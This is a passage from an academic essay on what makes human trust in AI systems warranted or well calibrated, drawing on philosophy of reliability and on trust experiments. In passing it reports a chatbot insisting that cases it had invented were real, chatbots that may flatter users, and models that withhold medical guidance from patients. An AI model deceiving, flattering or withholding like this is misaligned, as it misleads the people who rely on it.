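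Observed accuracy is one possible cause of warranted trust. If the firm trusts its system because 188 of 200 memos proved correct, and would have trusted it less if it had found only 120 correct, its trust is both warranted and outcome-calibrated. Outcome-calibrated trust has to follow scored results, but warranted trust can follow anything that depends on the system's quality, including scored results.

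Jacovi and colleagues do not account for a common kind of trust, in which people trust a system because they trust the company that made it. This is trust in other people, and they consider it ill-defined to ask whether it is warranted in their sense. An expert's opinion raises the same difficulty, because the user must decide whether to trust the expert. This is a large gap, since a customer may know little about a product beyond the company's reputation. But one can still ask whether the product's trustworthiness causes the customer's trust. If the company would lose its reputation by selling bad systems, then trust based on that reputation depends indirectly on how good the systems are.

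### Measure, alter, measure again

Jacovi and colleagues describe a three-step experiment based on the causal definition. Researchers first measure a person's trust in a system. They then change how trustworthy the system actually is, for example by handicapping it, improving its predictions or replacing it with an oracle that is always right. Finally, they measure the person's trust again, and the amount of change indicates how much of that trust is warranted.

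Suppose engineers cut a system's accuracy from 90% to 60%, and later make it produce nonsense. Three users try each version for a while and rate their trust from 0 to 100, where 85 means they expect that version to be right 85% of the time.

| User | 90% accurate | 60% accurate | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 85 | 55 | 5 |
| Eli | 85 | 85 | 10 |
| Farah | 40 | 10 | 0 |

When accuracy falls to 60%, Dana's rating drops by 30 points and Eli's doesn't change, so by this comparison Dana's trust is warranted and Eli's is not. Farah's rating also drops by 30 points, so Farah does as well on the test as Dana, despite expecting both versions to be right far less often than they are. The test therefore measures something close to what Lee and See call resolution, not calibration.

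The result also depends on what users can learn between the two measurements. Another user, Grace, trusts the system because an auditor certified it last year. If engineers damage the system today and nobody repeats the audit, Grace's rating stays at 85, like Eli's. But if the system had been this bad during the audit, a competent auditor would have refused the certificate and Grace would not have trusted it. Her trust therefore meets the definition but fails the test. To distinguish her trust from Eli's, researchers would have to alter the system and then have the auditor examine it again. This makes the test expensive for the indicators that users need when they can't judge the outputs.

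### Altering a system without an answer key

Miller argues that experiments on explanations cannot measure warranted trust unless the researchers vary the system's trustworthiness. A good explanation should lower trust if the model is poor, but many studies count an explanation as successful when it raises trust.

Miller describes three designs from earlier research. In one, people use a better and a worse system and then choose which of the two should do each of a series of tasks, without seeing the answers in advance. In another, each person uses a single system and chooses between relying on it and doing the task alone. The remaining design, by Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann, uses individual cases on which the researchers know whether the system is right. If participants take equally long in both comparisons, its measure of trust is

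trust = I(user's answers, system's answers) ÷ I(user's answers, right answers)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one set of answers reveals about the other. A value above 1 means too much trust and a value below 1 too little. This measure indicates whether the level of trust is right, but it requires an answer key, which Miller notes is often not available. The first two designs can do without one, because researchers can make the worse system by adding noise to the answers of the better one.

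The reason is easiest to see with yes-or-no questions. If a system is right at rate a, and researchers reverse a random fraction q of its answers, its new accuracy is

a′ = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = a − q(2a − 1)

Reversing some of a system's answers at random lowers its accuracy, as long as the system was more accurate than a coin flip. Researchers can do this without knowing the right answer to any question. Reversing 37.5% of the answers, for example, lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%.

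But without an answer key, the researchers don't know the system's original accuracy, so they can't tell how far it has fallen. The same reversals would take a 70% system to 55%. If Dana gave ratings of 85 and 55 in both cases, the ratings would fit the first system fairly well, but the initial rating would be 15 points too high for the second. The researchers would see the same drop in trust either way. Adding noise can therefore test whether trust responds to quality, but not whether the level of trust is right.

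Noise may also produce the wrong kind of error. A partner would notice if someone deleted random sentences from a memo, but might not notice that the memo omits a controlling decision. To test for such omissions, the firm's engineers could block the system's access to one court's decisions and see whether partners' trust falls. They would have to use invented clients, since no responsible firm would give partners damaged memos on real cases. Miller accepts that researchers can't measure the effect of explanations on warranted trust in field studies where they can't alter the system.

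### Why warrant comes in degrees

The phrase "theoretically possible to manipulate" makes the definition very easy to satisfy. The formula requires only that some change in capacity would change the trust, and a severe enough failure would reduce almost anyone's trust. Eli, for example, ignores a fall to 60% but loses nearly all trust in a system that produces nonsense.

Scharowski and colleagues observed this kind of reaction while testing a questionnaire about trust. They showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated vehicle that behaved either well or badly. The bad chatbot claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000 and that the sky is brown, and the bad vehicle seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian. On a scale from 1 to 7, trust averaged 4.57 for the good chatbot and 2.00 for the bad one, and 4.10 for the good vehicle and 2.06 for the bad one. If any loss of trust after any failure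 were enough to make trust warranted, nearly all trust would be warranted, including that of the user who likes the interface.

It is more useful to ask how strongly trust responds, and over what range of quality. One simple measure is the change in trust for each point of change in accuracy:

responsiveness between w₁ and w₂ = (T(w₁) − T(w₂)) ÷ (w₁ − w₂)

Between 90% and 60%, this value is 1 for Dana and 0 for Eli. The range matters as much as the value. The law firm needs partners whose trust would fall if the share of correct memos dropped from 94% to 85% and the extra errors looked like ordinary legal writing, much more than it needs partners who would notice nonsense.

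Jacovi and colleagues partly accept this view. They treat warrant as something that trust either has or lacks. They concede that this is unrealistic because trust varies by degree, but argue that it makes sense for one contract at a time. Yet their own test yields an amount rather than a yes or no. Miller prefers to think of trust as a sliding scale, perhaps a probability, and Liao and Sundar treat the fit between trust and trustworthiness as a matter of degree.

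Trustworthiness must also come in degrees. No existing legal research system can get every memo right, so if the contract required that, none would be trustworthy and nothing could cause warranted trust. The contract has to state a rate instead, such as 94 correct memos in 100. A partner's trust can then have several causes at once, including some that depend on the rate and others, such as the layout of the memos, that do not.

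### Experiments in which trust fails to follow

Few experiments have altered trustworthiness by a realistic amount. In 2021, Jacovi and colleagues called this area of research underdeveloped. In one experiment they cited, from 2020, 197 people with experience of machine learning saw charts of which factors mattered most to a model that predicted people's incomes. For about half of the participants, the researchers rearranged the labels so that the least important factors appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it as no less ready for deployment, and few people in either group voiced suspicion. Because the researchers altered the charts and not the model, they tested whether people notice a broken indicator.

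*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment, in which 4,927 American adults read AI-generated answers to nine search queries on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Some answers came with reference links, which raised trust just as much when they were broken or invented as when they were valid. Participants who saw links also clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw none.

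How to describe this result depends on the contract. If the contract is that the sources are real, the researchers changed the system's trustworthiness and trust didn't change. If the contract is that the answer is correct, the quality of the answers stayed the same and the links increased trust without good reason. The extra trust is unwarranted either way. However, the participants had nothing at stake, and they might have examined an answer about their own health more carefully.

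Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had a language model answer 150 questions that patients had asked on a medical website, and asked four physicians to judge the answers. Based on their verdicts, 56% of the answers fell into a high-accuracy group and 44% into a low-accuracy group. Laypeople then rated a selection of the AI answers alongside answers by doctors, without knowing which were which. They rated the high-accuracy AI answers as more trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the low-accuracy ones as about as trustworthy as the doctors'. They were also quite willing to follow the low-accuracy advice, some of which could have harmed them.

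Accuracy seems to have affected these ratings, but far too little. The evidence is indirect, because the two groups of AI answers dealt with different questions, and an answer could count as low-accuracy if most of the physicians merely had doubts about it. Still, a layperson can't spot an error in a fluent medical answer as easily as one in the chatbot videos, such as the claim that the sky is brown.

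### What makes a cue warranted

Designers can't control what users know, but they can choose what information to display. Liao and Sundar use the term "trustworthiness cue" for any information in a system that contributes to people's trust in it, such as an accuracy figure, an explanation or a certificate. They call a cue warranted if it meets three conditions:

- *Truthfulness*: the system's creator uses the cue without intending to deceive.
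- *Relevance*: the cue reflects something that makes the system trustworthy, namely its ability, the intentions behind it or the soundness of its process.
- *Calibration*: the cue leads the intended users to a level of trust that matches the quality it reflects.

Designers can check calibration with the manipulation test, in which they change the underlying quality and see whether trust changes with it. Liao and Sundar suggest that, when this test is impractical, a cue will probably work if users have the ability and motivation to examine it carefully, or if it doesn't trigger an unfounded rule of thumb. Such rules include "a system that offers explanations must be capable" and "numbers are a sign of intelligence."

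The truthfulness condition can miss invented references, because a model can produce a false link without its developer's knowledge and nobody need have intended to deceive the reader. The failure shows up only when we check calibration, because trust stays the same whether or not the links are real. Honest cues can also have unwanted effects. Li and Aral found that colouring passages by the model's confidence lowered trust overall, even when the colours marked confident passages as well as doubtful ones. In the law firm, a note on each memo saying that software has confirmed every citation would be true and relevant, but it would do harm if partners took it as evidence that the legal reasoning was sound.

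To guard against deliberate deception, Liao and Sundar recommend cues that are expensive to produce, such as thorough documentation, a record of successful audits or certification by an established board. They borrow the idea from evolutionary psychology, where a costly signal is reliable if an individual of poor quality can't produce it. They acknowledge that the expense would burden small companies. However, a rich developer with a poor system can pay for thorough documentation as easily as for a polished interface. An expensive cue separates good systems from bad ones only if it is harder to obtain for a bad system. Certification would meet this condition if bad systems failed the board's examination no matter how much their developers spent.

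## Trust justified by a reliable process

A certificate that bad systems cannot obtain deserves trust because of how the certifying board reaches its verdicts. Some philosophers likewise judge beliefs in general by the process that produced them. Applying their view to AI gives another test of appropriate trust, which is whether the trust comes from a process that usually gets things right.

### Process reliabilism

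Alvin Goldman proposed process reliabilism in 1979. On this view, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, quote Goldman's comparison of such a process to a good espresso machine. A bad machine can produce one good cup by luck, but if a good cup came from a reliable machine, the next cup is more likely to be good too. Even a reliable process sometimes fails, so a justified belief can be false. The believer also doesn't need to know that the process is reliable.

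A belief can be justified in this sense even when the trust behind it is unwarranted. In the earlier example, a user trusts a good model because of its polished interface. If the user believes whatever the model outputs, most of the resulting beliefs are true, so Goldman's definition seems to make each of them justified. But the user's belief that the model is trustworthy comes from looking at the interface, which is a poor way to judge AI systems. The two kinds of belief can come from different processes, so one can be justified without the other.

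### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek adapted Goldman's view to computer simulations because nobody can follow every step of a large simulation. The philosopher Paul Humphreys called such processes "epistemically opaque". If justification required following every step, nobody could ever be justified in believing the result. Under Durán and Formanek's *computational reliabilism*, people are justified in believing it if the simulation is reliable.

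Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for calling a method reliable. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated is untrustworthy if the program meant to randomize its starting positions doesn't do so. The methods used to show that a simulation is reliable must therefore be reliable too, and Durán and Formanek leave open where this chain ends.

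Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the account to machine learning and contrasts it with transparency. Under transparency, a person is justified in believing an output if someone has shown how the algorithm reached it and the person has reason to accept that account. One of Durán's examples is BenevolentAI, a system that searched biomedical data and identified baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a treatment for COVID-19. A supporter of transparency would trace the links between genes, diseases and drugs that led the system to baricitinib. A computational reliabilist would look outside the algorithm for "reliability indicators", which Durán sorts into three kinds:

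- *Technical performance* covers how developers collect data, choose a design, test outputs and handle errors. Durán cites the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine whose software faults exposed patients to overdoses. Its makers had tested it too little, its error messages were cryptic, and it had no backup safety mechanism.
- *Scientific practice* covers the expertise of the people involved and how well they build established concepts and theories into the system. Expertise can be local. IBM's Watson for Oncology did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the best judgement of local doctors.
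- *Social validation* covers the debates, experiments and replications through which a community accepts or rejects the results. After BenevolentAI's finding, other researchers warned that baricitinib could weaken patients' defences against other viruses, and the team accepted limits on who should receive it.

Durán considers good technical performance necessary but insufficient. For instance, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia rated patients with asthma as low-risk. This was statistically accurate, but physicians considered the system unreliable. They had assumed that it compared patients who received the same care, but care differed with the patient's background.

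Durán's definition of a reliable algorithm is ambiguous about the role of indicators. It requires that the algorithm produce true outputs most of the time and that people have built and maintained it using various indicators. If the indicators are only evidence of how often the algorithm is right, two equally accurate systems are equally reliable, however their developers built them. If the indicators are part of what reliability means, accuracy is not enough, which is what Durán concludes about a classifier meant to recognise criminals by their faces. On this second reading, reliability is more than a tendency to be right, which departs from Goldman's account. Durán also acknowledges having no complete answer to how to weigh conflicting indicators.

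### Justifying a level of trust

Computational reliabilism concerns belief in a system's outputs. In *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, Ferrario (2024) asks instead when people are justified in their opinion of the system itself. Ferrario calls that opinion a *credence*, a belief held with a certain degree of confidence, and separates a system's actual trustworthiness from the trustworthiness its users perceive. On this account, a credence is justified if and only if it comes from an assessment process that tends to produce credences that match actual trustworthiness.

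One way to write this condition is

Pr(|credence − actual trustworthiness| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

where the probability covers the assessments that the process would make, ε is the tolerated gap, and δ is the tolerated chance of exceeding it. Nickel's condition for a valid test has the same form.

For example, suppose a system gets 94% of its memos right. Henry redoes 200 memos chosen at random, a method that gives an estimate within three points of the truth about 95% of the time. By bad luck, he finds 196 correct and trusts the system at 98%. Ines trusts it at 94% because she copied that figure from the vendor's brochure, although such brochures usually exaggerate. Henry's trust is justified even though it is four points too high, while Ines's is unjustified even though it matches the system's accuracy. Ferrario's definition still judges trust by calibration, but over the long run of a method's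 results instead of in a single case.

*Through the Sands of Time* (Ferrario, 2023), an earlier abstract, argues that computational reliabilism needs a clear definition of trustworthiness. Supporters who apply the theory to AI say that people are justified in believing a system's predictions are trustworthy because a reliable system made them. But they count the system as reliable because it tends to make trustworthy predictions, so the justification is circular unless trustworthiness is defined independently.

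The charge of circularity is fair against that wording, and Durán and Formanek also sometimes describe a reliable simulation as one that yields "trustworthy results". The charge doesn't defeat the basic idea, though, because Goldman defined reliability by true beliefs, and truth doesn't depend on anyone's trust. Durán's 2025 definition likewise refers to true outputs, where "true" means adequate for the purpose. Ferrario's own account avoids the circularity by treating actual trustworthiness as something developers measure while they design a system. But Ferrario grants that actual trustworthiness is generally unknown once the system is in use, when users most need to know whether their assessments match it.

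Ferrario's definition also differs from the causal one in the previous section. Suppose that almost every legal AI system on the market gets about 94% of its memos right. A lawyer who expects 94% accuracy from every system without examining any would nearly always be close to the truth, so the lawyer's trust might count as justified. But that trust wouldn't fall if one of the systems got worse, so it isn't warranted. Whether a process counts as reliable depends on the range of cases used to measure it, and excluding this lawyer would require testing the method on systems of varied quality, including some that nobody sells.

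### Reliable over which cases?

Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, describes a user who cannot see an image and learns only that an AI system has labelled it as containing a dog. The system scored above 90% on its test images. Almost any machine learning system would be unreliable if measured on all possible inputs, even though that might seem the natural way to decide whether the user's belief is justified.

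Most possible images are meaningless static, and many realistic ones are unusual. In a 2019 experiment that Buijsman cites, a vision model recognised vehicles perfectly in ordinary positions but misclassified them in 97% of possible poses. It labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough and a motor scooter doing a wheelie a parachute. A system's reliability can also change when circumstances change. During the COVID-19 pandemic, programs that had predicted product demand well became highly inaccurate because people suddenly bought far more masks and hand gel.

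Buijsman thinks that people can still gain justified beliefs from such systems, so reliability must depend on a smaller range of cases. One suggestion, based on Peter Graham's work, is to count only normal circumstances. But training data may leave out normal cases, and designers may misjudge what their system can do. For example, a program that infers gender from photographs was about 99% accurate for white men but only 65.3% accurate for the group on which it did worst, although all of these faces were normal cases.

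Another suggestion is to define the process more narrowly, for example as "believing the system about upright vehicles". Buijsman replies that most philosophers classify such processes by the believer's evidence or way of thinking. The user who can't see the image has the same evidence each time, namely that the system gave a certain answer.

Buijsman instead proposes measuring reliability on inputs similar to the one at hand. Computer scientists have ways to measure such similarity. For two loan applications x and x′, one is

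dist(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

where k runs over features such as age and income, and MADₖ measures how much feature k usually varies. Dividing by it prevents income from swamping age just because incomes differ by larger numbers. Buijsman also restricts the range to similar content. If the system reports a hammer, what matters is how often it is right when it reports hammers and how often it misses hammers that are there. Finally, its success in this range must not be an accident. Training on similar cases is one way to meet this condition.

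By this standard, a partner should judge a tax memo by the system's record on tax questions, not by its overall accuracy. But two tax questions can look almost identical and have opposite answers because they arise in different states, so measuring the similarity of legal questions would need considerable legal knowledge. The range of questions can also be too narrow. If it includes only the question this memo answers, the system's reliability is either 0% or 100%, and the partner would have to know whether the memo is right to know which.

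### Rare but egregious errors

Humphreys raised a different difficulty in a 2020 talk. When a system is right very often, one more error may make no noticeable difference to its accuracy but still be bad enough that people should stop considering the system reliable. Humphreys called these "statistically insignificant but serious errors". For example, a face-matching program that has always identified the right suspects might wrongly identify an innocent person as having been at a crime scene.

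Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) illustrates the problem using the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which broke up about 37 seconds after launch in 1996. Its engineers had reused software from the Ariane 4 that converted a measure of horizontal velocity into a format too small for the new rocket's higher values. The software had an excellent track record because it had worked on the older rocket and in the tests for the new one.

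Durán accepts that the objection is serious and replies by tracing such errors to chance or to faulty reliability indicators:

| Source of the error | Example | Durán's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | A one-off miscalculation | Run the system again under similar conditions, and treat the error as systematic if it recurs |
| An indicator that holds only in some conditions | Face recognition when people wear masks | Suspend judgement until the old conditions return or developers adapt the system |
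| An incorrect indicator | Facial measurements as signs of criminality | Adopt a better indicator once one is available |
| A missing indicator | NarxCare counted drugs prescribed for a patient's pets as the patient's own | Let the relevant community examine the output and, if necessary, overrule the earlier assessment |

The first response works badly for language models, which can give different answers to the same question. If a model invents a case in one run out of 20, a second run probably won't. The error would then look like bad luck, although the model has a stable 5% chance of inventing a case. Durán has particular reason to count that chance when judging reliability, having defined reliability as a tendency and not merely a track record.

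The other responses help people decide what to think after they have noticed an error, but do little to reveal errors nobody has noticed. If a disastrous error occurs once in 10,000 memos, the firm's sample of 200 has about a 2% chance of including one. Durán concedes that the list of responses is probably incomplete and that relying on social scrutiny is a partial return to human judgement. Experts can't examine every output without losing the benefit of the system, so Durán reserves this scrutiny for critical cases.

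Part of Humphreys's objection is about cost, and counting losses instead of errors can address it. A system that makes a $1,000 mistake in 6% of its memos costs an average of $60 per memo. One that makes a $1 million mistake in 0.1% of its memos costs an average of $1,000 per memo, although it errs far less often. But Humphreys also argued that a bad enough error casts doubt on whether the source understands the subject. If a lawyer once cited the law of the wrong country, a client would wonder about the rest of the lawyer's advice. Such an error is evidence about how the source arrives at its answers, so it can justify a larger loss of trust than its effect on the error rate alone would.

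### Who must be able to assess reliability

In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) argue that computational reliabilism attributes reliability to the wrong thing. A computer's output becomes someone's belief only after the person has interpreted it, so the whole process must be reliable, including the interpretation. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", an inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while a developer who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The developer's belief can therefore come from a reliable process and the operator's from an unreliable one, even though both saw the same output.

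The main example is a rescue robot that maps radiation in places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The map is currently designed for radiation from solid objects, but radiation in a contaminated room could also come from other sources. Gamma rays can mask alpha and beta rays. A police officer who doesn't know about these limitations may form false beliefs even when the robot works as designed.

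Schmidt and Blatt add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the stakes. In an example they borrow from debates about knowledge, a person who remembers that their bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but should check the opening hours if it would mean disaster. Errors in a radiation map can endanger the public and the emergency services, so the robot and its operator need to be right very often.

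Developers who work closely with the operators may be able to judge all this themselves. Most users, their superiors and the public cannot, so Schmidt and Blatt hold that these groups need certifiers, institutions that assess systems by recognised standards and remain under expert scrutiny. The certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a *construction model*, which lists the system's main parts and how they interact, its important design choices, the problems that the developers expect and the steps taken to address them. Computational reliabilism therefore still requires some transparency. The certifiers should also examine how people use the system and how well their training prepares them for its limitations.

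For the law firm, a single reliability figure for the AI system may therefore mislead. A tax partner who can spot a doubtful argument forms beliefs through a more reliable process than a trainee who accepts every memo, even though they use the same system. A certifier would have to test both processes.

### Obligations that come from a system's function

Reliabilists measure how often a system is right but don't settle what it ought to be right about. Simion and Kelp (2023) begin with that question in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and hold that an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Its *design function* is what its makers intended it to do. It often also has an *etiological function*, which is something earlier systems of its kind did successfully that helps explain why people still make them.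 Cutting, for example, is both the design function and the etiological function of a knife.

A system's design function can conflict with its etiological function, which explains why systems of that kind continue to exist. Simion and Kelp give priority to the etiological function in such cases. Suppose a cancer-detection system works exactly as designed, but its design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It is less trustworthy than a normal system because recognising tumours is what keeps such systems in existence. Simion and Kelp use the same idea to decide when a system should give people an explanation. A credit-scoring system plausibly should, because rejected applicants need to know how to improve their scores. A complicated diagnostic system may not need to give one to patients who would understand little of it.

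The account explains why a developer can't make a system trustworthy just by promising less. It is less helpful for a new kind of system, which has no history of success. A system's history can also give it the wrong function. If chatbots survive in the market because their users enjoy being agreed with, then agreeing with users partly explains why the chatbots exist, and the account risks treating flattery as an obligation. *Virtues for AI* (2025) reports another objection, from Carter and Nyrup, that such functions are too narrow and specific to make a system trustworthy in general. This objection matters less for a contract limited to legal memos than for an assistant that answers questions on any subject.

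### Grounds for relying on a particular output

Simion and Kelp assess a system, and Ferrario assesses a way of judging systems. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, ask whether a particular user has adequate grounds to rely on a particular output. They take accuracy for granted as a requirement and add three conditions:

- *Epistemic humility*: the system communicates the limits of its competence in a way that users can act on, and keeps doing so throughout a conversation.
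- *Epistemic access*: users can, in practice, inspect the evidence for an output, see how the system selected it, and challenge the result.
- *Resistance to epistemic injustice*: the system doesn't discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are.

A system must meet all three. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate a lack of humility with *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in which two American lawyers filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The chatbot first presented the cases without any warning. When one of the lawyers asked whether they were real, it said they were, a second failure that a test of the first answer alone would have missed.

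A citation doesn't guarantee that the source supports the answer. Magesh and colleagues found that three commercial legal research tools made invented or unsupported claims in response to between 17% and 33% of queries. Some of these answers cited real cases that didn't support the point.

For the third condition, Karnatak and colleagues cite IatroBench, a test of medical questions. Given the same clinical facts, the models gave more complete guidance when the question was presented as coming from a physician rather than a patient. In one example, a psychiatrist received detailed instructions for safely reducing a dose, while a patient with the same problem was told to see a professional. An automated judge found no harmful omission in 73% of the responses that a physician had rated as harmful.

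Checking these conditions reveals failures that an average accuracy figure hides, but Karnatak and colleagues leave how much humility or access is enough to judgement and testing in each setting. The access condition is also very demanding. A patient who can't evaluate the evidence for a diagnosis would lack adequate grounds to rely on it, however accurate the system. Simion and Kelp, by contrast, would allow the system to be trustworthy without giving the patient an explanation. The law firm's partners would also lack adequate grounds to rely on most of the 9,800 unchecked memos, because they don't have time to verify them.

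## Cases in which the definitions disagree

Trust can match a system's observed accuracy without being warranted, and it can be warranted without matching. There are four combinations:

| | Trust matches observed accuracy | Trust does not match |
|---|---|---|
| Warranted | A partner trusts the memos at 94% because 188 of 200 sampled memos were correct | A user's trust falls whenever accuracy falls, but is always 20 points too high |
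| Unwarranted | Someone reads a stopped clock at the one moment when it is right | A client trusts a system at 95% because of its polished interface, though it is right 60% of the time |

The partner's trust is appropriate under both definitions and the client's under neither. The other two cases divide them.

### Right by luck

In Bertrand Russell's example of the stopped clock, someone happens to look at a clock at exactly three, not knowing that it stopped at three. They trust it completely and their only reading is correct, so their trust is outcome-calibrated. But it is unwarranted, because they trust the clock for looking like any other, and would have trusted it just as much at half past three, when it would have been wrong.

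A larger sample wouldn't help if every reading came from the same time of day. Suppose the person looks at the broken clock every working day at three, when church bells confirm the hour. After a year the clock has been right about 250 times out of 250, and more readings at three would never reveal the fault. Repairing the clock wouldn't change the person's trust either.

A record can also mislead because someone selected it after seeing the results. Suppose 1,024 programs each predict ten yes-or-no court rulings by flipping a coin. Each program has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, so on average one will have a perfect score, and about 11 will get at least nine right. If a firm tests them all and buys the one with the best record, that program will still get about half of its future predictions wrong.

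If the firm trusts a program with a perfect score at 100%, its trust matches the record. The trust is unwarranted because the firm would have found a program with a perfect or nearly perfect record whether the programs were good or bad. If all 1,024 had been right 90% of the time, about 357 would have had perfect scores, and the firm would have trusted the one it bought just as much. A perfect score would be much better evidence if the firm had picked one program before testing it, since a coin-flipper would then have only one chance in 1,024 of getting that score.

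A defender of outcome-calibrated trust can reply that the observed accuracy should include every program the firm tested. Together they got about 5,120 of 10,240 predictions right, or half, which shows that they were guessing. This reply works when the buyer has all the results, but a vendor may show only the winner. Bowyer, King and colleagues (2020), in *The "Criminality from Face" Illusion*, warn of a similar problem in research called "data dredging", in which developers keep adjusting a system's training to raise its score on one test set. They suggest keeping the test set hidden and limiting how many systems people may submit.

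### Always 20 points too high

Jonah expects every system's accuracy to be 20 percentage points higher than it is. He trusts a system at 95% when its accuracy is 75%, and at 80% when its accuracy is 60%. His trust is never outcome-calibrated, but it is warranted under the test that Jacovi and colleagues proposed, because it falls point for point with the system's accuracy.

Jonah's error does no harm if he has to choose between the two systems, because he trusts the better one more. It can do harm if he has to decide whether a single system is good enough. Suppose a faulty memo costs a firm $10,000, and a check that would catch the fault costs $1,000. A memo is then worth checking if it has more than a 10% chance of being faulty, so a partner should check whenever trust is below 90%. Jonah trusts the 75% system at 95%, so he sends its memos out unchecked. This saves $1,000 per memo but loses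 an average of $2,500 to faults. He trusts the 60% system at 80%, so he correctly checks its memos.

Because the error is so regular, subtracting 20 points corrects it once someone has scored enough answers to discover it. No fixed correction would help a user who trusts every system at 95%.

### A new system with no record

A developer has built 12 legal research systems by the same methods, and each has gotten between 90% and 95% of its memos right. It releases another, and a partner expects the new system to be right about 92% of the time. Nobody has scored any of the new system's answers, so the outcome-based definition cannot determine whether the partner's trust matches its observed accuracy. Using the 12 earlier systems as the record would match trust to the accuracy of a family of systems instead of the system in use.

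The partner's trust is less clearly warranted than it seems. The development methods make the system good and are also the reason the partner trusts it. If a file became corrupted just before release, the system would get worse, but the partner would trust it as much as before. But if the developer had dropped its usual methods and the partner had heard about it, both quality and trust would have fallen.

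### Truetemp

The philosopher Keith Lehrer used an imaginary patient, Truetemp, to ask whether reliability can be enough for someone who has no grounds for believing in it. Beddor (2026) retells the story in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*. During an operation, a surgeon secretly implants a very accurate thermometer in Truetemp, along with a small computer that turns its readings into thoughts. After leaving the hospital, Truetemp has the thought that it is exactly 74.5 degrees outside. He believes it and never checks it against anything else.

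Under the simplest form of process reliabilism, Truetemp's belief is justified because a reliable process produced it, but Lehrer denied that Truetemp knows the temperature. Mattey (2002) explains in the lecture notes *Chapter 7, Externalism and the Truth Connection* that Lehrer was concerned with knowing that one's information is correct. This requires assessing where the information came from, which Truetemp has never done. Lehrer's opponents can answer that Truetemp has "animal knowledge", which requires the right connection to the facts but no reflection on it. Mattey considers the dispute sterile because each side is analysing a different kind of knowledge.

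Truetemp's beliefs depend on the temperature, but his trust in them doesn't depend on how well the implant works. If the implant read ten degrees too high, he would believe the wrong temperatures just as firmly. His trust is therefore unwarranted, even though it matches the accuracy of his beliefs, as a thermometer would show.

The problem with Truetemp's belief may be that he ignores evidence against it, rather than that he lacks grounds for it. Beddor favours this explanation. Ordinary people can't sense the temperature so precisely, and Truetemp has no reason to think he is different. To separate missing grounds from contrary evidence, Beddor imagines a baby with reliable clairvoyance who comes to believe that its father is in the kitchen. The baby has no grounds for trusting this power, but it hasn't lived long enough to have grounds for doubting it either. Beddor is inclined to call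 the baby's belief justified.

If that is right, reliability can be enough for someone who has no reason for doubt, but adults who use AI usually have one. A law firm partner who has read about AI systems inventing cases has a reason to doubt even a well-written memo, and needs some evidence to counter that doubt. A lack of published results is also suspicious if the vendor has been selling the system for years, though it is no reason to distrust a newly released one.

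### The face classifier

A classifier's high accuracy is weak evidence for a conclusion that its labels don't support. Wu and Zhang (2016) trained classifiers to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and defended the work in *Responses to Critiques on Machine Learning of Criminality Perceptions*, which includes their original paper. They used identity photos of 1,856 Chinese men, 730 in the criminal group and 1,126 in the non-criminal group. Their best classifier, a neural network, labelled 89.51% of the photos correctly, compared with the 61% that a program would get by labelling every man a non-criminal.

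Durán gives the accuracy as about 95%, based on a figure of 0.954 in the paper. That figure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher criminality score to a randomly chosen photo from the criminal group than to one from the other group. Accuracy is instead the share of photos the network labels correctly.

The photos of criminals came from the police. The others came from the internet, and organisations such as law firms and estate agents had taken most of them for their websites. Any consistent difference between the two sources would help the network separate the groups. Wu and Zhang tried to rule out such explanations. When they assigned the labels at random, accuracy fell to 48%, which suggests that the network had not simply memorised the photos. But random labels also mix the two sources, so this test can't show whether the network had learned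 to recognise the source. They also added noise to hide the traces of particular cameras, and accuracy fell to 77% at the highest noise level. Noise would not necessarily hide signs of social class, and Wu and Zhang later speculated that their classifiers would do worse if they controlled for class.

Bowyer and colleagues showed that a classifier meant to identify criminals can score well by detecting the source of a photo. They trained a simple classifier on police mugshots and on faces from an unrelated collection, and it told the two apart 95.86% of the time. When they gave it 689 photos from a third collection, in which they expected almost nobody to have a conviction, it labelled 63% of them criminal.

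They also argue that no correct label exists. Suppose a man is photographed before he thinks of a crime, while he plans it, after he commits it, in prison and after his release. Nothing in his face changes to mark him as a criminal, so a researcher has no sound basis for deciding which photos to label "criminal".

Whether the two definitions agree depends on the contract. If the contract is to tell the two sets of photos apart, a person's 90% trust in the network, based on its test score, is both outcome-calibrated and warranted. If the contract is to recognise criminals, the trust is unwarranted, because it depends on the network's skill at separating the sets and would be just as high if the network could not recognise criminals at all. It is still outcome-calibrated for anyone who accepts the labels as ground truth. Wu and Zhang admitted that taking convictions at face value had been "a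 serious oversight".

Durán uses the case to argue that high accuracy does not justify believing an output. A defender of outcome-calibrated trust can answer that the labels are at fault, since nobody ever showed that the network could recognise criminals accurately. That answer is right, because accuracy at one task doesn't justify beliefs about another. It also applies to Durán's comparison with Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the positions of the planets well but was wrong about how they move. But nobody could have found the mistake from the network's scores alone. Somebody had to ask what the network was responding to.

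### Does the cause matter once the level is right?

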